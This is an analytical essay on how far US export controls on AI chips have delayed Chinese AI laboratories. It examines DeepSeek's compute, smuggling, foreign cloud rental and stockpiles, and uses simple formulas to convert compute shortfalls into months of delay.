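People who doubt that the controls worked usually point to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose V3 and R1 models surprised American rivals in the winter of 2024–2025. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the 2022 rules. The company therefore had years of experience with large clusters, and plenty of hardware for experiments, before the US restricted anything it needed.

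*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.8 million chip-hours for all of V3's training on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. That cluster was about 0.3 per cent of the A800s and H800s that CSIS counts in China. V3 is poor evidence of what a laboratory can do without good chips, because its training needed only a small number of chips, which were legal to buy until October 2023.

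The report also gives enough detail to calculate training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (The dataset that Mertens and colleagues used implies nearly 20 times more, probably because it counts all 671 billion parameters, most of which are idle for any given token.) The calculation covers only the final run, and DeepSeek's published costs also exclude earlier research and experiments, which often take more compute.

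On the Epoch index, GPT-4.5 is only 4.5 points ahead of DeepSeek's V3 and about 2 points behind its R1, although OpenAI probably used 35 to 175 times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek used to train V3. DeepSeek's methods were evidently very efficient. But nobody knows how good a model the same researchers would have trained with ten times the compute, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek would have gained nothing from more chips.

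In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers. After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service for developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. In its report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, the company attributed the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to its smaller amount of training compute. These statements aren't neutral, since a company that wants chips has reason to complain about shortages, but they agree with the results of the controlled experiments.

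Relying on DeepSeek also introduces selection bias, because it became the standard example by succeeding. A Chinese laboratory that abandoned a promising model for lack of chips would have published nothing, and analysts would be unlikely to hear of it. A fair test would follow all the Chinese laboratories that existed in 2022, including those that fell behind or gave up.

### Which way the biases run

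Chinese laboratories had several ways to reduce the effect of the controls. The next table gives the likely direction of the error from ignoring each one when comparing China with the US.

| Complication | Why it matters | Estimated effect of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Laboratories lose less compute than import figures suggest | Too low |
| Smuggling | Actual compute falls less than recorded compute | Too low |
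| Foreign cloud services | Chinese companies use chips that official counts place elsewhere | Too low |
| Distillation | American training runs improve Chinese models | Too low |
| Published research | Chinese laboratories adopt methods that others found with more compute | Too low |
| State funding | Extra money makes up for some of the lost compute | Usually too low |
| Efficiency work | Scarcity leads to better algorithms | Too low for the direct effect |
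| Other US restrictions | They harm Chinese AI without changing compute | Too high |

Stockpiles matter most in the first years. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times in November 2026 that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*). He expected more trouble when they needed larger clusters to train the next generation of models. A study that ends soon after a new restriction would therefore find little effect even if the eventual effect is large. Sastry and colleagues also mention reports that China was stockpiling chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of expected controls, which would inflate imports beforehand and exaggerate the fall afterwards.

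Nobody can measure smuggling well, but some of the known cases are large. US prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, although its database's coverage of China's AI computing power has stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. With so much of the total missing, a large change in smuggling could go unnoticed.

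Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without smuggling any. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department had long advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, although the position of Chinese customers was less settled. The Korea Times cites an estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. ByteDance and Tencent may also each buy up to about 100,000 H200s under licence, but must keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A count of chips inside China misses both the rented chips and the H200s kept abroad, so a study would have to count chips by owner or user instead of location.

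Distillation creates another error, even if the compute figures are right. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. If a Chinese laboratory learns from a model that an American company trained with far more compute, the American company's chips have raised Chinese capability. The further ahead the American models are, the more Chinese laboratories can learn from them, so distillation narrows the gap most when the controls would otherwise have widened it.

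This route has changed too. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter from the US government that required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The paper also describes an earlier framework that would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The government withdrew that framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. If officials restrict models and chips at about the same time, a study of either policy will pick up some of the effect of the other.

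Published research has a similar effect, because a Chinese laboratory with few chips can still read papers by researchers who had many. Even a perfect comparison of China and the US would therefore miss part of the total effect of hardware, because it would measure what happens when one country loses chips while the rest of the world keeps making discoveries. If every country lost chips, there would be fewer discoveries to read about. American laboratories can also copy DeepSeek's published methods, which would raise American capability and make the controls look more harmful to China than they were.

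The effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of state funding, which came both before and after them. Bonnet and colleagues point to two large programmes of public support for Chinese semiconductors, and Sastry and colleagues report the view that China was working towards independence in chips long before October 2022. Some of this money would have raised Chinese capability even without the controls, which violates the assumption that the two countries were on parallel paths.

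The controls may also have increased wasteful spending. AI Frontiers suggests, on what it calls weak evidence, that they led state-owned companies to buy AI chips for political reasons, and cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused. Counting idle chips as compute biases the estimate of compute's effect upwards. Suppose the controls halved the number of chips in use, but purchases of idle chips kept the total at three-quarters of what it would have been. Dividing the loss of capability by the fall in total chips would more than double the estimated effect, because on a logarithmic scale that fall is less than half the fall in chips in use.

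The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek a reason to write code that kept its chips busy while data moved between them. Whitfill worried about this kind of response, in which a shortage of chips changes the quality of algorithms. But it isn't clear how much of the work was a response to the controls. Every laboratory can use savings in compute, and DeepSeek's engineers might have done much of it with unrestricted chips.

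The China Initiative biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Aghion and colleagues found that it lowered the average quality of publications by Chinese researchers with American partners. If some of that damage reached AI laboratories after 2022, researchers studying the chip controls would mistake it for an effect of the lack of compute.

Most of these errors make compute look less important than it is. A finding that the controls barely reduced the capability of Chinese models would therefore be weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. A large measured reduction would be more informative, provided that other restrictions and idle chips could not explain it.

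The US rule on foreign data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026 may offer a better natural experiment. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more processing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be well over that limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Researchers could compare Chinese laboratories that had relied on foreign data centres with those that used chips at home, since both have the same government and can read the same papers. But in the same week Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, so the laboratories using chips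 at home were losing access to new ones too.

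## How should the estimates be used to judge export controls?

An export control on chips affects AI through several steps. No single study covers them all, and each kind of evidence applies to a different step. The control denies a country some chips. Smuggling, rented chips and domestic production replace part of the loss, and companies divide the compute they still have among training, research and serving customers. As a result, a capability arrives later, or fewer people can use it.

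| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Rule to chips denied | Company accounts, customs records, deliveries under licence |
| Chips denied to compute lost | Smuggling cases, foreign data centres, domestic chip output |
| Compute lost to cuts in training, research or service | Laboratory budgets, limits on customers |
| Cuts to delay | Scaling experiments, elasticity estimates, growth of effective compute |

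An error at one step carries over to the next. Suppose a rule denies a country four-fifths of the chips it would have had, but other sources replace half of the missing chips. The country keeps 60 per cent of its compute, which is a 1.7-fold cut. An estimate that ignored the replacements would put the cut at fivefold.

### Compute left and compute lost

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. His unit is the H100-equivalent, which rates a chip by its arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

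| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million is about 14 per cent of the world's 20 million. A companion article in ChinaTalk reached the same figure by starting from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, though its author allows that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

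Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports allege the diversion of nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these reported cases, Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of smuggling becomes public, and it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of grey-market sellers in China and how much each one sells.

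Estimates of even legal sales differ widely. ChinaTalk counts about 237,000 A800s and H800s, less than a third of the 790,000 that CSIS counted. The choice of unit also matters. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models. The same shipment can therefore add little to training and a lot to deployment. Comparisons of chip specifications, such as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026), help to estimate the performance gap that a rule might create, but not how many chips reached China.

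Counting chips overstates how far China's domestic production can replace imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About a third of these AI chips depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, so Epoch AI expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

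Renting grew partly because of a gap in the rules. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that the US announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide licence requirement, but replaced it only in November 2026. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore. Just before the replacement took effect, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cited a forecast that remote access would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk's median already implies more than a third. The new rule has already led Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, to cancel a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. It has also led Samsung and TSMC to halt some shipments of chips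 they make for Chinese customers.

These figures measure how much compute China has under the controls. The compute it lost is the difference between that amount and what it would have had without them. Calculating the loss requires an estimate of how much Chinese companies would have bought, which isn't in any sales record.

### What a shortfall costs in months

Suppose two countries use the same algorithms, but one has S times less compute. If its effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the other's present level after t years, where gᵗ = S. The delay in years is therefore

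ln S / ln g.

For a fivefold shortfall, the formula gives these delays:

| Growth of compute | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 12× a year | 8 months |
| 2× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 11 months |
| 4× a year | 10× a year | 40× a year | 5 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because the lagging country reaches any given level sooner, but the leader still has five times as much effective compute at any one time.

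Fourfold growth in compute matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports slower growth in the world's supply, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the supply only if the laboratory takes a larger share, so delays may lengthen when that becomes harder.

Delays depend on the logarithm of the change in compute, so even large changes shift dates by only a few months. If compute grows 12-fold a year, halving a country's compute delays it by 3.3 months. If smuggled chips are a third of the compute inside China, as Epoch AI's median implies, removing all of them would set China back about two months. Removing all the compute that ChinaTalk counts as smuggled or rented would set it back about three and a half months.

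The formula can also convert each side's gain or loss from a chip sale into time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that the US loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 it exports. The H200 and Nvidia's faster B200 need the same scarce memory, so the institute estimates that each H200 made for China displaces B200s with 1.7 times its performance. If all 879,000 chips the US approved for China had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added about 30 per cent to the compute in ChinaTalk's count, a gain of roughly 40 days. The US holds about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so its larger loss of compute would have set it back only about two weeks.

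These calculations all assume that companies cut every use of compute in the same proportion and that capability depends only on effective compute. A company may instead protect its largest training run and cut the compute it uses for experiments or for serving users. Where methods bring larger gains at larger scale, a fivefold shortfall in compute causes a more than fivefold shortfall in effective compute.

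### When the shortfall keeps growing

Now suppose that the restricted country starts with five times less compute than the leader, and that its compute grows only twofold a year while the leader's grows fourfold. Algorithms improve threefold a year in both countries. After two years the leader has multiplied its effective compute by 12², or 144. The restricted country has to grow 5 × 144 = 720-fold to reach that level, which takes

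ln 720 / ln 6 = 3.7 years.

It gets there 1.7 years late. The delay starts at 11 months and grows by about 4.6 months for every year the leader advances.

This result assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms at any time. That would be true if methods spread freely, because the restricted country would then lose nothing by doing less research. If methods took six months to arrive, the restricted country would reach the leader's year-two level after 4.0 years.

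If the restricted country had to find its own methods, the delay would be much longer. In the production function used earlier for a hardware freeze, with staff doubling each year and mattering as much as compute, cutting research compute to a fifth immediately slows discovery by a factor of 2.2. Algorithmic efficiency then improves about 1.6-fold a year at first and only about twofold a year later. The country takes 4.9 years to reach the level the leader reaches in year two.

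Learning from the leader's models has the opposite effect. After two years, the leader has 20 times as much compute. If distillation and published research cut the compute needed to match the leader's model tenfold over the next year, and the restricted country's compute doubles, it can match that model by the end of the year.

| How the restricted country gets its algorithms | Time to reach the leader's year-two level | Delay |
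|---|---|---|
| Learns from the leader's models | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Gets every method at once | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Gets every method six months late | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Relies on its own research | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |

The hardware is the same in every row. Increasing the initial shortfall from fivefold to tenfold would add less than five months to the delay. Because the delay depends so heavily on how methods spread, an analyst who knew China's chip count exactly could still be wrong about it by a year or more.

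### Misreadings on both sides

Supporters and critics of controls can both mistake compute's share of past progress for the effect of a restriction. A supporter might point out that compute accounts for 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's score in one regression. A critic might reply that 44 per cent of progress came from algorithms, which no customs officer can stop. Neither figure gives a delay. The share does have a proper use, because the formula can also be written as

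delay = compute's share × ln S / ln(yearly growth of compute).

Judging a chip rule requires knowing the size of the compute shortfall it causes as well as compute's share of AI progress. If compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold shortfall equals about 14 months of compute growth. Since compute's share is 56 per cent, that shortfall equals about 8 months of overall progress.

Critics also infer from a single efficient model that export controls have failed. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from DeepSeek-V3's short training run that hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. That is correct, but the controls can still delay progress. An efficient method offsets a chip shortage only until rivals adopt it, and DeepSeek published its methods. A laboratory with five times as many chips can use them and again have five times as much effective compute.

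The first export rules still allowed sales of the chips that trained V3. Former officials told the analyst Gregory Allen that the US government knew by December 2022 that this would undermine its policy, but it did not act for another ten months. V3's success is therefore better evidence that the rules were badly drafted than that restricting compute has no effect.

Supporters make a similar mistake when they credit the controls with a gap that would have existed anyway. Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share imply that the US has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a delay of nine or ten months if compute grows 12-fold a year. But American companies might have bought more chips even without the controls. If Chinese companies would then have had half as much compute as American ones, the controls account for only about six months of the delay.

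Huawei's small share of the market for AI data centres outside China also doesn't show how much the controls reduced its sales there. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei has almost no presence in that market. The one deal it found, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, fell through when the Malaysian government retracted the announcement. Controls on chipmaking tools probably contributed to Huawei's absence, since it can't make enough chips even for customers in China. But AI Frontiers also recognises that Nvidia became the default supplier because its chips and software were better.

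A chip shortage may hurt deployment more than capability, but debates about whose models are best tend to ignore deployment. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, while the number of people a company can serve with a given model is roughly proportional to the number of chips it has. Losing half its compute might put a company three months behind in capability and halve the number of customers it can serve.

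China shows signs of such a shortage. An Asia Society commentary reports that Zhipu AI capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their previous number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices or weaker demand could explain part of that. The sign-up cap shows that Zhipu had too few chips for its customers that month, but export controls may not have been the reason, since any company can underestimate demand.

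Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of this kind of loss, because running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but about 3.4 times less arithmetic. So for some uses, Chinese chips could be much better substitutes than their H100-equivalents suggest, if Huawei could make enough of them.

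Chinese companies can also let others run their models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it already has. Anyone abroad can then run the model on their own chips. A shortage of servers in China therefore limits what Chinese companies earn from their models more than it limits how widely those models are used around the world.

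### What the policy positions assume

CSIS analyst Barath Harithas argues that export controls will matter more over time. He says China can already gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs, but a frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030, and a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would then no longer be enough.

The near-term part of this argument is plausible. A quarter of the compute in ChinaTalk's count would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, close to what xAI had at the end of 2025. But those chips have different owners, many are abroad, and nobody has shown that they could work as one cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

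The long-term part requires Chinese compute to keep growing more slowly than American compute. If both grew at the same rate, a fivefold shortfall would put China eight months behind both now and in 2030. There is decent evidence that the growth rates differ. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and that their share has fallen, although these figures exclude smuggled chips, whose number has risen. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's between 2025 and 2027, even if Huawei doubles its output every year.

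Unequal growth makes the delay longer over time, but CSIS predicts that China will "hit a wall". A wall would require a scale below which better methods no longer help, and the scaling experiments found smooth curves with no such threshold. Harithas also says China could get around the wall by inventing algorithms that need much less compute.

The Asia Society commentary instead argues that the controls work by leaving Chinese laboratories unable to serve their models to the world, though it accepts that they have built competitive models with less compute. This is easier to defend than a claim about capability, because the loss of service is roughly proportional to the loss of chips. The argument is weaker in attributing the shortage of compute to the controls, because reports of idle AI chips in China suggest that poor management of data centres is also to blame. If so, importing more chips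 would help the laboratories less than the commentary suggests.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware because smuggling is widespread, developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and countries now compete to get AI into use as well as to build the best model. The first reason is about how much compute the controls remove, and by ChinaTalk's count, evasion does restore a good deal of it.

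Better algorithms can partly replace compute, and very fast algorithmic progress would shorten the delay caused by a fivefold compute shortfall from eight months to five. But better algorithms also make each chip more valuable, and researchers need chips for the experiments that produce them. Wider use of AI needs chips too, except where small models are good enough. The third reason, the argument from algorithms, therefore partly supports the controls. Chatham House itself would keep export controls and add limits on training compute, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on what people can ask a model to do.

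Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) examines the value of a delay. If AI far beyond human ability is close, a lead of a few months might be decisive. If it isn't, the US gives up sales in the world's largest chip market for little benefit. The estimates in this literature can't settle the value of a delay because they measure only its length, and Brookings is right to separate the two.

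Its factual premise looks less plausible now, however. In February 2026, it said that scaling seemed to have hit a wall, with only modest gains on some benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 16 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. This is evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't show that compute produced the gain or that superintelligence is near.

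"Plateau" could also mean two things with different consequences for the controls. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, a fivefold shortfall would take 18 months to make up instead of 8, so the controls would cause a longer delay. If effective compute kept growing but stopped improving models, a shortfall would have little effect on capability, although it would still limit deployment.

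Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese laboratories, argued for them in 2025. It told the US government that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and that the first nation to develop it would gain a decisive advantage. CSIS also favours controls, but on the opposite premise. If the decisive moment comes in 2027, a shortage that becomes serious only towards 2030 comes too late. Anthropic's argument therefore needs evidence that controls reduce compute quickly, and stockpiles make a quick reduction less likely.

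### Costs that need their own evidence

Delaying China's AI progress is the intended benefit of export controls, but the controls may also have drawbacks. Critics say they speed up China's chip industry, reduce the money American chipmakers have for research, and provoke retaliation, such as limits on rare earth exports. Estimates of how compute affects capability can't be used to test these claims.

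The evidence on export controls is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one CSIS study that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms, and another that warned Chinese companies would design American parts out of their products. The Asia Society commentary disputes the claim that the controls pushed China to make its own chips, noting that China has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014. The controls therefore didn't start that effort, but they may have accelerated it.

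Export controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment probably have opposite effects on Chinese chipmaking. Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, while blocking equipment limits how many chips Huawei's suppliers can make. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had received the machines it was due to get from 2019. This is conjecture, but if it is even roughly right, the two kinds of control together have slowed Chinese chipmaking.

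If there is good evidence that chip development has sped up, the delay calculation could use a higher growth rate. In the earlier example, with methods spreading freely, the restricted country reached the leader's year-two level after 3.7 years. If the loss of imports led domestic factories to expand so quickly that the country's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of twofold, it would take 3.3 years. For the controls to backfire, China would have to end up with more compute than it would have had with free imports. Suppose its compute would have grown fourfold a year without controls, and that the controls initially cut its compute to a fifth but raised its growth to fivefold a year. China would then need about seven years to reach the level it would have had without controls.
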